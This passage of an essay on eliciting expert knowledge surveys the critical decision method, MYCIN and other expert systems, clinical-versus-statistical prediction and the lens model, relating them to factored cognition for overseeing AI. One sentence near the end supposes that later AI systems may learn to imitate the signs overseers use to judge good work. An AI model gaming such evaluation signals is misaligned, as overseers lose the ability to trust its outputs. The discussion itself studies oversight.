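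Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied to the sceptics in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), arguing that people can report what they are paying attention to, at the time or immediately afterwards. Someone multiplying 24 by 36 in her head can say the intermediate numbers as they come up. Reports become unreliable when a question asks for something the person never attended to, such as the effect of a stocking's position, or for a general account of many past decisions, because the speaker then has to infer an answer. "What did you notice just then?" is therefore a safer question than "How do you usually decide?" A meta-analysis of 94 studies by Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best (2011) found that thinking aloud had almost no effect on performance, whereas asking people to explain their thinking did change it.

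Experts may also have a motive to invent reasons. Gigerenzer asked hundreds of executives about their important professional decisions. Many relied on gut feeling but would not admit it in public, because they feared blame for a decision they could not explain. Some companies hired consultants to justify intuitive decisions after the fact. An oversight scheme that penalizes unexplained judgments could likewise lead its experts to invent reasons.

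### The critical decision method

Gary Klein and colleagues developed a better way of asking, called the critical decision method, while studying the commanders of firefighting crews. It is a form of cognitive task analysis, a family of interview and observation techniques for learning what skilled people notice and decide. Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, describe it as an interview about a single incident.

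1. **Choose an incident.** The interviewer looks for a real case, preferably from the previous three months, in which experience made a difference and a less experienced person might have failed. Errors are also useful. Routine cases are less so, because the textbook may cover them.
2. **Hear the whole story.** The expert describes what happened from beginning to end, with as few interruptions as possible. This puts the interviewer in the position of a listener and keeps the expert's own emphasis.
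3. **Build a timeline.** The two go back over the events and set down their order and duration, together with what the expert knew at each point. Experts often draw a map as well. Gaps and contradictions show up at this stage.
4. **Probe the cues.** Wherever the expert's understanding of the situation changed, the interviewer asks what she saw, heard or remembered. In one fire the colour of the smoke indicated how hot the fire was. In another, the commander recalled a billboard that had crashed into the street after its supports burned away, and ordered the crowd to move back.
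5. **Probe the decisions.** The interviewer asks what else the expert could have done, what she was trying to achieve, and where a novice would have gone wrong.
6. **Vary the facts.** What would have happened if the crew had not acted? In a study of wildland firefighters, this question brought out expectations that the commanders had not mentioned and that explained why they acted.

The question about novices in the fifth step is useful because experts often have no rejected options to report. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, recall that the researchers had expected fire commanders to compare two options, but the commanders usually thought of only one and imagined carrying it out to see whether it would work. Asking such a commander why he preferred his plan to the alternatives invites him to make up a comparison, which the question about novices avoids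 by not assuming that he considered any alternatives.

The method follows part of Ericsson and Simon's advice, since interviewers ask what someone noticed on a particular occasion. It doesn't follow the rest, because the interview takes place weeks or months later. Klein and MacGregor found that memory for critical incidents seemed quite good even after a year, and pointed out that people had thought about and discussed these events in the meantime. But people can also tidy up a story as they retell it. Klein and MacGregor describe their analysis of the decision points as largely inferential, and Kahneman and Klein say that such interviews give researchers a basis for inferences about the decision process. The resulting list of cues is a set of hypotheses that still need to be tested.

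Interviewers can also choose the wrong expert. Klein and MacGregor warn that rank and years of service don't always reflect skill, that the most senior people may have no time, and that the best performer may dislike talking. The interview itself is hard to split because each question depends on the answers before it, as with the auditor tracing a payment. If interviewers took fifteen-minute turns, each new one would have to read the transcript before continuing.

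### What the neonatal nurses knew

The method's best-known result comes from intensive care for newborns. Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter (1993) interviewed nurses who could detect that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. According to Kahneman and Klein, the nurses could not at first describe how they knew. By taking them through specific incidents, the researchers identified a range of cues and patterns. Some had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Crandall and another colleague then confirmed the findings with nurses from a different hospital and built a training programme on them.

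The interviews are good evidence that experts who say "I just knew" can explain more when questioned, but weaker evidence that the nurses named everything they relied on. A second group of nurses agreed with the cues, which shows that the cues are common knowledge among experienced staff. Finding out how well each cue predicts infection requires comparing it with what later happened to the babies.

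In *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, Militello (1995) studied how nurses recognize necrotizing enterocolitis, a bowel disease of newborns that killed 20 to 40% of those who developed it. Its early signs are easy to mistake for those of an immature digestive system. Militello interviewed 14 experienced nurses, whose managers had nominated them as experts in assessing patients, and five nurses with one to three years in intensive care. In interviews lasting one and a half to two hours, Militello asked the nurses for a case in which they had correctly suspected the disease, one in which they had wrongly suspected it, and one in which they had missed it. Including the mistakes guards against a weakness of the method, because hunches seem more reliable than they are when people describe only their successes.

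The incidents contained 117 points at which a nurse's assessment changed. On a sample of these, two raters agreed well about which signs the nurse had used (a kappa of 0.81, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), but much less about what she had done (0.50). Nursing textbooks often listed the signs of the disease without separating early from late ones. The nurses' accounts gave Militello a graded scheme:

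- After one or two early bowel signs, such as a swelling belly, the nurse begins to suspect the disease and watches for more.
- If two or more of these signs appear together with signs of infection, she usually calls a doctor or the charge nurse, so that the baby's feeds can be stopped if necessary.
- Any late sign, such as a hard or discoloured abdomen, calls for a doctor immediately.

The interviews turned much of the nurses' intuition into a short procedure that another worker could follow, but one of the signs of infection on Militello's list is "look of the baby". Judging that sign still takes intuition, and a worker who had never seen a sick newborn would not know what to look for. Experienced nurses also judged each sign against what was normal for that infant, so a worker would need the baby's chart as well as the list.

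Militello was surprised to find few differences between the two groups, and suggested that two years of nursing may be enough to learn these strategies. With only five nurses in the less experienced group, the study could easily have missed a difference. But if the suggestion is right, much of the knowledge was relational in Collins's sense, because nurses learned it fairly quickly on the ward and nobody had put it in the textbook.

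Experts can also disagree about which cues matter. In *Using the Delphi technique and critical decisions method*, Saravanan, Jones and colleagues combined incident interviews with a Delphi study, in which a panel answers questions over several rounds and sees the group's answers between rounds. They used the results to design simulations that teach nursing students to recognize sepsis in adults. Such a panel can remove a cue that is only one nurse's superstition, but it can also remove a real cue that only one nurse has noticed.

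### How much experts leave out

Richard Clark, Carla Pugh and colleagues (2012) tried to measure what experts omit. They asked trauma surgeons to describe how to insert a shunt, a temporary tube that keeps blood flowing, into a damaged artery in the leg. Surgeons who worked from memory left out nearly 70% of the necessary decisions. There were only four surgeons in that group, though. The list of necessary decisions came from a cognitive task analysis that another surgeon approved, so a surgeon who did the operation differently would count as having forgotten something.

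One test that avoids this problem is to give the description to a stranger and see whether the stranger can do the task. William Stanley, Robert Mathews and colleagues (1989) had people practise control tasks like the sugar factory and then explain to someone else how to do them. The performers improved well before their explanations helped others, but after long practice the explanations did begin to help. The same check works for a tree. Before relying on an expert's written account, one can give it to workers who have nothing else and score them on cases the expert did not discuss.

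Colby Tofel-Grehl and David Feldon (2013) ran a broader test of this kind by pooling studies of courses built on cognitive task analysis. They found an average advantage of 0.87 standard deviations over other training. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trainee on such a course did better than about 81% of the comparison group. This is a large effect, but some of it may come from other changes to the courses, since a new course usually differs from the old one in more than its source material.

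Language models could make such interviews much cheaper, but there is little early evidence that they can recover tacit knowledge. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (Zuin et al., 2025) used a model to question simulated employees and reconstruct descriptions of a company's data. The model recovered about 95% of the information over 864 runs. But the simulated employees' information was already in words, so the experiment tested the relational part of the problem, which is whether a model can find the right person and keep asking. Testing the rest would require human experts, and outsiders who try to do the work from the model's notes.

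## Writing expertise down as rules: the record of expert systems

In the 1970s and 1980s, AI researchers in many fields asked experts how they made decisions and wrote the answers down as short rules, roughly as Militello did with the nurses. A program, called an expert system, then combined the rules to reach its own decisions. A person could read each rule separately, so these systems are the largest trial so far of breaking expertise into small, explicit pieces.

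### How MYCIN reasoned

MYCIN, which a Stanford team built in the 1970s, advised doctors on treating blood infections and meningitis. It eventually had about 500 rules. *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter of the team's book about the project, gives one of them: if an organism came from the blood, is a gram-negative rod (a description of its staining and shape), grows without oxygen and entered the body through the gut, then there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.9) that it is *Bacteroides*. The 0.9 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 to 1 that expresses how much the conditions should strengthen belief in the conclusion or, if negative, weaken it. According to *The Certainty-Factor Model* (Heckerman, 2016), certainty factors became the standard way for rule-based systems to handle uncertainty.

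MYCIN used backward chaining. It started from a question, such as which organism was responsible, and looked for rules that could answer it. If a rule depended on something unknown, MYCIN looked for other rules that could establish it or asked the doctor. Take three rules, of which the second is the one above and the others are made up for illustration:

1. If the patient has recently had bowel surgery, the organism entered through the gut (0.7).
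2. If the organism came from the blood, is a gram-negative rod, grows without oxygen and entered through the gut, it is *Bacteroides* (0.9).
3. If the patient has an abscess in the abdomen, the organism is *Bacteroides* (0.4).

MYCIN tries rule 2, and the doctor enters the laboratory findings. Nobody has said how the organism got in, so MYCIN turns to rule 1 and asks about surgery. The doctor says yes, which makes entry through the gut certain to degree 1 × 0.7 = 0.7. A set of conditions is only as certain as its weakest member, so rule 2 supports *Bacteroides* to degree 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. The patient also has an abscess, and rule 3 contributes 0.4. When two rules support the same conclusion with strengths x and y, MYCIN combines them as

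x + y(1 − x),

which gives 0.63 + 0.4 × 0.37, or about 0.78. If the certainty of entry through the gut had been 0.2 or less, MYCIN would have dropped rule 2, which saved the doctor from answering questions about weak leads. A doctor who wanted to know the reason for the question about surgery could type WHY and see rule 1, then type it again and see rule 2.

### MYCIN against specialists, and XCON at work

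*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared MYCIN with doctors on ten difficult cases of meningitis. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods chose the cases from hospital records. MYCIN, five infectious disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a postdoctoral fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated the ten prescriptions for each case, without knowing who had written them or that one prescriber was a program.

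The raters judged MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable 65% of the time. The five faculty specialists averaged 55.5%, the best scored 62.5%, and the student scored 30%. MYCIN always covered the organism responsible, but two of the faculty specialists each missed a treatable one.

The study is good evidence that MYCIN was about as good as the specialists at this task. It is weak evidence that MYCIN was better, because there were only ten cases and its lead over the best specialist was two ratings out of 80. The study also used written summaries, so someone had already examined the patients and put the findings into words, and MYCIN never had to judge anything like the "look of the baby". The team planned a trial on hospital wards but never ran one, partly because a consultation meant typing answers to 50 or 60 questions.

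R1, later renamed XCON, went into daily use. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University developed it for Digital Equipment Corporation, which built computers to order from a large catalogue of parts. From 1980 the company used it to check that orders were complete and to work out where each part should go. McDermott reported in 1982 that the program did little searching because its rules had enough information at each step to determine the next one. The Towers of Hanoi puzzle breaks down well into steps for the same reason. Digital estimated that the program saved it tens of millions of dollars a year.

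*Major Lessons from This Work*, the last chapter of the MYCIN team's book, describes the problems that suit an expert system. They have a fixed list of possible answers, a single snapshot of the data is enough to solve them, and a limited vocabulary covers everything that matters. They should also take experts some time to reason through. This excludes tasks that an expert solves at a glance, including many of those that raise concerns about intuition.

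### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist and pioneer of expert systems, argued that the main obstacle to building these systems was getting knowledge into them. The phrase "knowledge acquisition bottleneck" covers several problems. In some, people fail to state what the expert knows, while in others each statement is reasonable but combining them causes trouble.

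Interviewing experts was slow because their knowledge was hard to state, though it did come out eventually. At Stanford, the expert described a rule to a "knowledge engineer", who added it to the program and reran old cases. If any answers had got worse, they discussed why. The expert then tried new cases until something went wrong, and they started again. The team wrote a program called TEIRESIAS to let experts correct the rules themselves, but the infectious disease specialists never used the whole program routinely.

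Extra time helps less if experts state rules they don't follow. In *Classification Accuracy*, Ben-David and Mandel (1995) asked business students to grade about a hundred imaginary lecturers and then write rules describing how they had done it. Of the 39 students who did the grading, only 14 finished the rules to their own satisfaction. Ben-David and Mandel also trained a neural network on 70% of each student's grades and used it to predict the rest. The students' rules had about four times the mean squared error of the networks. But the students were not expert decision-makers, and they wrote only one version of their rules, whereas builders of expert systems revise theirs over a long period.

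When experts disagree, the problem is combining their views, because each view may be sensible on its own. The MYCIN team had no method for merging rules from experts who used different concepts, so it gave one person the job of keeping the rules consistent. A Stanford professor warned the team that even if the local specialists agreed on the certainty factors, those on the East Coast probably would not.

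Rules can interact badly even when one expert wrote them all. The MYCIN team had assumed that experts could write new rules without looking at the existing ones, and had to qualify this assumption. In the example above, the surgery and the abscess might both result from the same burst appendix. The combined figure of 0.78 would then count one piece of evidence twice. Nothing in MYCIN prevented this, so the people writing the rules had to notice it.

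*Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, another chapter of the book, describes a case in which the result depends on how someone divides the knowledge into rules. Suppose any of three signs suggests a disease with certainty 0.5. If a single rule covers all three signs, a patient who has all of them gets 0.5. If each sign has its own rule, the same patient gets 0.875. Weak evidence also accumulates quickly, since twenty rules of strength 0.2 together give 0.99. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985) points out a deeper flaw in the arithmetic, which is that the formulas for combining certainty factors are inconsistent with the original definition of those factors.

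The team argued by email in 1976 about small rules, each covering a single finding. Victor Yu was writing meningitis rules with certainties as low as 0.05, which were meant to add up. William Clancey objected that a doctor who saw six such findings together might say they made no sense in combination and ask why someone had given this patient steroids at all. That question would never come up if each finding had its own rule. Yu kept the rules small because combined rules would be far more numerous. Ten yes-or-no findings need only ten small rules, but they have 1,024 possible combinations.

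MYCIN performed well despite these problems, partly because its task tolerated imprecision. Clancey and Greg Cooper reran the ten meningitis cases with every certainty factor rounded to 0, ±0.5 or ±1. The list of suspected organisms changed in nine cases, but the treatment changed in only three, probably because one drug often works against many organisms. A tree of workers can't count on the same tolerance in other tasks.

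Maintenance involves both kinds of failure. Elliot Soloway, Judy Bachant and Keith Jensen reported in 1987 that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules and that about half of them changed every year. New products brought new facts to state, and anyone who changed a rule also had to consider how the change would affect the other rules.

An expert system lacks common sense when its rules leave out things that everyone knows. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, deliberately entered into MYCIN that a sample had come from the amniotic fluid of a male patient, and MYCIN accepted it. The MYCIN team had written a rule that male patients are not pregnant, but apparently no rule that applied this to the source of a sample. Anyone who thought of the missing rule could have supplied it, but there are countless such facts, and nobody knows in advance which ones the program will need.

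### Rules from experts and rules from examples

Michalski and Chilausky (1980), in *Knowledge Acquisition by Encoding Expert Rules Versus Computer Induction from Examples*, tested an alternative to interviewing experts. They made two sets of rules for diagnosing soybean diseases (15 diseases, by Mooney's (1990) count). They wrote one set from plant pathologists' descriptions of how they made diagnoses. A program produced the other by induction, working out rules that fitted a few hundred cases pathologists had diagnosed.

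Michalski, Davis and colleagues, in *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois*, report how the two sets did on 340 test cases:

| | Rules from experts | Rules from examples |
|---|---|---|
| Correct disease ranked first | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Correct disease somewhere on the list | 96.9% | 100% |
| No diagnosis | 2.1% | 0% |
| Average number of diseases listed | 2.9 | 2.6 |

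The experts' rules put the correct disease on a list of about three almost every time, so the pathologists had evidently described most of the relevant signs. The rules were much worse at ranking the diseases on the list. Each rule gave the important signs 80% of the weight and the merely confirming signs 20%, and averaged the signs within each group. The pathologists' diagnoses of actual cases evidently contained information about weighting that their stated rules lacked. To get that information, an interviewer may do better to ask for many judgments on particular cases than for a general rule.

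The induction program, however, relied on people to choose which features of the plants to record. It also received background knowledge from experts, as Ben-David and Mandel point out. Their student experiment left out such knowledge, and the learned models still performed better.

An earlier version of the soybean comparison, from 1976, had a similar result. Bratko and Michie's *Some comments on rule induction* gives the accuracy as 83% for the expert's rules and over 99% for the induced ones. They call such experts "subarticulate" and say it is a regular finding that experts can supply good examples even when they can't explain their decisions. The article discloses that Michie was a director of a company that sold induction software.

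There are also some doubts about the soybean data. Bloedorn (1992), in *Soybean data explanation*, passed on an analysis by Marion Edwards, who could not reproduce the results for the experts' rules from a public copy of the data. The copy contained contradictions and was probably not the data used in the original study, so this failure doesn't refute the result. But Edwards also found that for one leaf disease the experts' rule required normal or high rainfall, while the induced rule required normal or low rainfall. The public data fitted the induced rule, and a different set of Michalski's data fitted the experts' rule. The program may therefore have learned its rule from incorrect records.

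### Would more computation have helped?

In the 2018 talk that Ought published, Stuhlmüller accepted that factored cognition resembles this older kind of AI. To solve a problem from the middle of a mathematics textbook, for example, short-lived workers might have to translate the relevant pages into precise statements and reason from those. He said factored cognition was an attempt to succeed where the older approach had failed. He argued that its main advantage was that it could use exponentially large computations, because nobody would run them in full.

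If every worker in a tree asks two others, a tree thirty levels deep has about a billion workers at the bottom. Amplification doesn't require hiring them, because a model approximates the whole tree after about thirty rounds of imitating a team of three. This works only if each round of imitation is accurate enough, and Stuhlmüller expected that some subjects would almost certainly resist it. Machine learning has improved greatly since 2018, which makes accurate imitation more plausible, but the first teams still have to know how to split the problem.

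A huge budget would help most with rules that interact. Yu could not write a rule for every combination of findings, but a tree could give each combination to a worker, who might notice that the steroids made no sense. Forty findings have about a trillion combinations, so the approximation would be essential.

MYCIN's designers did not use full probability theory, partly because of the computation and partly because they could not get experts to supply all the numbers it required. A larger tree doesn't produce those numbers. Belief networks reduced the problem by recording which facts depend directly on which others, so experts don't have to supply a probability for every combination. Heckerman and Shortliffe show in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks* that these networks overcome many of the limitations of certainty factors.

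More computation helps less when experts can't state accurately what they know. If a pathologist gives the wrong weights, a tree that applies them a billion times will still rank the diseases wrongly, and a model that imitates the tree will learn the same error. A large tree could instead search for rules that fit the pathologist's past diagnoses, as the induction program did. That would require the cases, and Stuhlmüller did expect trees to learn many abilities from data. More computation could also speed up the retesting that made interviews slow, but finding out which of two disagreeing experts is right would still require some record of how their cases turned out.

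The benefit for maintenance is mixed. Workers who look up parts in a current catalogue don't need new rules for each product, but a model trained to imitate them may need retraining when the catalogue changes.

A tree differs most from MYCIN in that its workers have common sense, which has little to do with the tree's budget. A person or a current language model would see at once that a man cannot have amniotic fluid, but the same worker has to see both the patient's sex and the source of the sample. If different workers read these two facts, the tree can repeat MYCIN's mistake.

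Relying on the workers' common sense also leaves some of the expertise unstated, so nobody can check it step by step. Stuhlmüller thought that a tree meant to go far beyond human ability probably could not use most of what its workers know about particular subjects. It would instead need general methods for learning concepts and reasoning with them, which he said seemed harder to get right than the examples in his talk.

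## Whole judgments compared with judgments made in parts

The soybean pathologists described most of the right signs but weighted them badly. Psychologists had already found this pattern in many other experts. They separated collecting information about a case from combining it into a verdict, two steps that experts usually take together. A person making a holistic judgment combines the information in their head, while mechanical combination uses a fixed rule or formula that works the same way for every case. Every tree of workers requires a choice between the two, because someone or something at the top has to turn the workers' reports into one answer.

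### The record since the 1920s

*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes an early contest. The sociologist Ernest Burgess picked 21 facts about prisoners in Illinois, such as their age, type of offence and whether they had ever held a job. He scored each fact 0 or 1 and added up the scores. One of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime after release, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five points.

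Burgess also compared this sum with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists. When the psychiatrists expected a man to keep to his parole, they were right 85% and 80% of the time, against 86% for a cut-off of ten points. When they expected a violation, they were right 30% and 51% of the time, against 51% for the cut-off. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", while the sum gave a prediction for everyone.

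Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, collected about twenty such comparisons in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). By "clinical" he meant holistic, and by "statistical" or "actuarial" he meant using a formula based on how often outcomes occurred in the past. The formula did at least as well as the clinicians in every study but one, and a later recheck found that one to be a tie.

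In 2000, William Grove and four colleagues pooled 136 comparisons of clinicians' judgments with formulas. The formula was clearly more accurate in 46% of them, the two methods were about equal in 48%, and the clinicians were clearly more accurate in 6%. So holistic judgment often did as well as a formula but rarely did better. Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues later found similar results in 48 comparisons, where clinicians did better in 10%.

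Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (2013), pooled 17 studies of hiring and university admissions, with 25 samples of people. They chose comparisons in which the human judges had at least as much information as the formula. The table gives the average correlation between predictions and outcomes, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

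| Outcome | Formula | Holistic judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| University grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic results | 0.47 | 0.46 |

Holistic judgment did better than the formula in only one of the 25 samples, in which university staff had rated 38 students. Kuncel and colleagues estimate that a firm hiring three applicants in ten loses about a quarter of the benefit of its selection system by combining the results holistically. But under the strictest correction for fitting weights to a small sample, the formula no longer did better for two of the five outcomes. Even a correlation of 0.44 leaves about 80% of the variation in job performance unexplained.

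### Why crude formulas are often enough

A linear model multiplies each cue by a weight and adds up the results. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), calls such a model proper if its weights are chosen to best fit known outcomes. The weights of an improper model are set some other way, such as by guessing or making them all equal.

Dawes tested both kinds of model on 111 graduate students at the University of Oregon. The cues were their test scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of their previous college, and the outcome was professors' ratings of them after some time in the department. The admissions committee's own ratings correlated 0.19 with the professors' ratings. A proper model scored 0.38 when tested on students not used to set its weights, and equal weights scored 0.48. The committee's figure comes from only 23 students and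 probably understates its skill, since the applicants it liked least never enrolled. The comparison between the two models doesn't have this problem. Weights fitted to a small sample partly reflect accidents of that sample, and Dawes estimates that they need 15 to 20 cases per cue to do better than equal weights.

Equal weighting requires putting the cues on a common scale. Suppose one applicant has a test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3, and another has 680 and 3.7. If the standard deviation, a measure of the typical spread, is 70 points for test scores and 0.25 for grades, the first applicant is ahead by 1 standard deviation on the test and the second by 1.6 on grades, so the second ranks higher overall. Few admissions committee members know these spreads, so most have to guess how much a difference in grades should count.

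Even two cues can help distinguish happy marriages from unhappy ones. In a study of 42 couples, one partner in each recorded how often they made love and how often they argued. Only two of the 30 happily married couples argued more often than they made love, while all 12 unhappy couples did.

Linear models work well when a higher value of each cue predicts a better outcome regardless of the other cues. The dinner with cream in every course does not meet this condition, because whether a creamy soup improves the meal depends on the other three courses. A formula that added up the course ratings would recommend the bad dinner.

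People are still needed to choose the cues and often to measure them. In a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn, expert doctors rated several features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity of each case. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients survived, but a formula that combined the same doctors' ratings of the separate features did predict survival. Dawes concludes that people are good at selecting and coding information but bad at integrating it.

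These results support using a formula to combine the workers' reports. They are much weaker evidence that each worker can judge well from only a fragment of the material, because Einhorn's doctors could see the whole biopsy when they rated each feature.

### The lens model

The psychologist Egon Brunswik compared judgment to looking through a lens. A judge can't observe the outcome directly and has to infer it from cues. In a 1955 study by Kenneth Hammond, for example, ten clinical psychologists estimated the IQs of 78 patients from four scores on the Rorschach inkblot test (Brunswik Society, 2025). The median correlation between their estimates and the patients' measured IQs was 0.47.

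Later researchers worked out an equation that shows where a judge's accuracy comes from. They fit one linear model to the outcomes and another to the judge's verdicts, using the same cues for both. Then

r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²),

where

- r is the judge's accuracy, meaning the correlation between verdicts and outcomes.
- Re is the correlation between the outcomes and the predictions of the best linear model. It measures how predictable the outcome is from these cues.
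- Rs is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the predictions of the linear model of the judge. It is low if the judge gives the same cue a different weight from one case to the next.
- G is the correlation between the predictions of the two models. It is high if the judge's average weights are about right.
- C is the correlation between the parts of the outcomes and of the verdicts that the linear models fail to explain. It is positive if the judge notices something real that the models miss, such as a telling combination of cues or a fact that isn't on the list.

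Researchers can also use the linear model of the judge to make predictions in the judge's place. The model uses no outcome data. It applies the judge's average weights the same way every time, so its accuracy is G·Re. It avoids the judge's inconsistency but also loses whatever insight C measures.

Suppose Re = 0.6, Rs = 0.7, G = 0.9 and C = 0.1. The model of the judge scores 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. For the judge, the first term of the equation is 0.54 × 0.7, or about 0.38, and the second adds about 0.06, for a total of 0.44. Inconsistency lowers the judge's score by 0.16, and insight restores about a third of that. If C is 0.5 instead, the second term is about 0.29, and the judge scores higher than the model, at 0.66. The two scores are equal when C is about 0.28.

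Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested this on a task that seemed to favour holistic judgment. Meehl had asked 29 clinical psychologists to tell psychotic from neurotic patients using their scores on a personality test's scales. Clinicians believed that the overall pattern of scores mattered and adding up single scales would work badly. Across 861 patients, the average psychologist scored 0.28 and the average model of a psychologist 0.31. According to Dawes, the model did better for 26 of the 29. C was only 0.08 on average, so the psychologists picked up little from the pattern that a linear model missed. A formula that added three of the scales and subtracted two others scored 0.44, compared with 0.39 for the best psychologist.

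*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) found the same advantage across 259 judgment tasks from 78 papers. Accuracy averaged 0.55 for the judges and 0.64 for the models of them. C averaged 0.05, partly because Karelaia and Hogarth assumed it was zero in the many laboratory studies that did not report it. In the tasks with expert judges, C averaged 0.17, but the experts were no more accurate overall than novices.

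Dawes knew of one published exception. In a 1976 study by Robert Libby, 43 bank loan officers tried to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74% of the time, and models of their judgments were right 72% of the time. Goldberg then rescaled some very unevenly distributed financial ratios and refitted the models, and 72% of the models became more accurate than the officers they were based on, so the original result depended on how the ratios were scaled.

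A group can also reduce inconsistency without a formula. When Goldberg averaged the verdicts of all 29 psychologists, the average scored 0.35, and a linear model of the average scored slightly less, 0.33. Averaging cancelled out much of the random error while keeping the psychologists' insight. But it requires all 29 people to read every case, which is expensive with psychologists but may be affordable with AI models.

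### Broken legs and cues that only people notice

Meehl himself raised a well-known objection to relying on statistical prediction. Suppose a table of past behaviour gives Professor Glotz a 90% chance of going to the cinema on a Friday, but the clinician knows that he has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would overrule the table, and nobody can list every such fact in advance.

Meehl accepted this, but replied that we can count how often clinicians are right when they overrule the formula. Suppose a formula makes 1,000 yes-or-no predictions and gets 900 right. A clinician correctly spots 20 broken legs among the 100 errors, but also overrules the formula in 60 other cases that only seem special. About five of those 60 overrides are right and 55 are wrong, so accuracy falls from 90% to 87%. Overruling helps only if the formula is wrong in more than half of the cases the clinician picks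 out. An overseer could therefore let the person at the top of a tree overrule the formula, as long as someone counts how often the overrides are right.

A formula can combine things that a person notices but no instrument records, like the "look of the baby" on Militello's list of signs. For the Apgar score, a nurse or doctor gives a newborn 0, 1 or 2 points each for heart rate, breathing, reflexes, muscle tone and colour, and adds them up. If an expert can't name a cue, her overall impression can itself be a number in the formula. Karelaia and Hogarth found signs that judges use unlisted cues. C averaged 0.13 when judges had to find or read the cues for themselves and 0.03 when experimenters supplied the values.

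Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, developed a test of whether experts have information that an algorithm lacks. They studied emergency patients with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. Hospitals can estimate the risk with the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, which uses nine facts about the patient. The researchers sorted 2,893 patients into 669 groups whose members matched on all nine. No formula using only those facts can distinguish between members of the same group. So if the patients whom physicians admitted did worse than the others in their group, the physicians must have used other information.

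The results pointed that way, but most groups contained only a handful of patients. Alur and colleagues also grouped patients by total score, and physicians' decisions still predicted bad outcomes at most score levels. This second analysis is statistically stronger but proves less, because a better formula might have extracted the same information from the nine facts.

Their general method lies between these two. It starts from a class of formulas that a hospital could realistically use and looks for sets of patients whom none of these formulas can usefully tell apart. Formally, a set S is α-indistinguishable if

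|Cov(f(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α

for every formula f in the class, where X is the recorded data, Y is the outcome and α is a small number. The covariance, Cov, measures how far the formula's predictions rise and fall with the outcomes. With decision trees that ask at most three questions, more than 5,000 different patient records reduced to seven such sets, and the physicians' judgments still added information. The physicians were not clearly more accurate overall than the risk scores. An expert can therefore improve a formula without being able to beat it. The information may also come from a more complicated use of the recorded data, not from anything the physician saw at the bedside.

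The same test can show whether a tree has lost something important. Someone who has read all the material judges a set of cases in which the workers sent up identical reports. If that person can tell which cases turned out well, the reports left out something important. This is a statistical version of the swap test, which compares two versions of a document that get the same report.

### Does the formula win by definition?

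Recht argues that the way Meehl posed the problem almost guarantees that the formula will win. The question has a short list of possible answers, the data are machine-readable, both sides get the same data, and the winner is whoever does better on average. Suppose 100 patients have identical data and 30 of them relapse. If the score is the average squared error, the best prediction for each patient is 0.3, which gives an error of 0.21. A clinician who has no further information but says 0.2 for half of them and 0.4 for the rest will typically get 0.22. In general, the best prediction depends only on the scoring rule and the outcome rate among cases with identical data, so it is a statistical formula.

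Recht's argument shows that some formula is at least as good as any judge who uses the same data, but not that anyone can find that formula from a limited number of past cases. Dawes's equal weights and Goldberg's models of the judge used no outcomes and still did better than the judges, which the argument does not guarantee. The proof no longer applies if the clinician has extra information, or if the task is to write a treatment plan instead of choosing between two answers. Meehl himself thought clinical expertise indispensable for open-ended questions.

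Recht also warns that formulas go out of date as the people they describe change. Kuncel and colleagues reply that the main components of job performance have stayed stable for decades, and that linear models keep most of their accuracy unless a weight changes sign. This reply is reasonable for hiring but less reassuring for judging AI systems, because a sign of good work in one generation of AI systems may be something the next has learned to imitate.

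### Putting off the overall verdict

Many decisions have no outcome data, and few boards would let a formula decide whether to buy a company. In 2019, Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony proposed a compromise called the mediating assessments protocol, in which people make a holistic judgment only after they have scored the parts.

1. Before studying the case, the decision makers list a handful of separate questions that should determine the answer. For a company they might ask about its finances, its technology, its managers and how well it would fit with the buyer.
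2. Different people answer each question from the evidence, without knowing how the others are turning out. Where possible, they give a comparison, such as "in the top quarter of companies we have considered".
3. The decision makers discuss one question at a time. Each of them writes down a score before hearing the others.
4. Only when every question has a score do they look at all the scores together and discuss the overall decision. They may depart from the average.

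The delay guards against the halo effect, in which an early overall impression colours every later rating. In the lens model, scoring the same questions for every case should raise Rs, while the free final judgment keeps C but lets some inconsistency back in. A cautious group could record both the average score and its final verdict, and later check, as Meehl advised, whether departing from the average improved its judgments.

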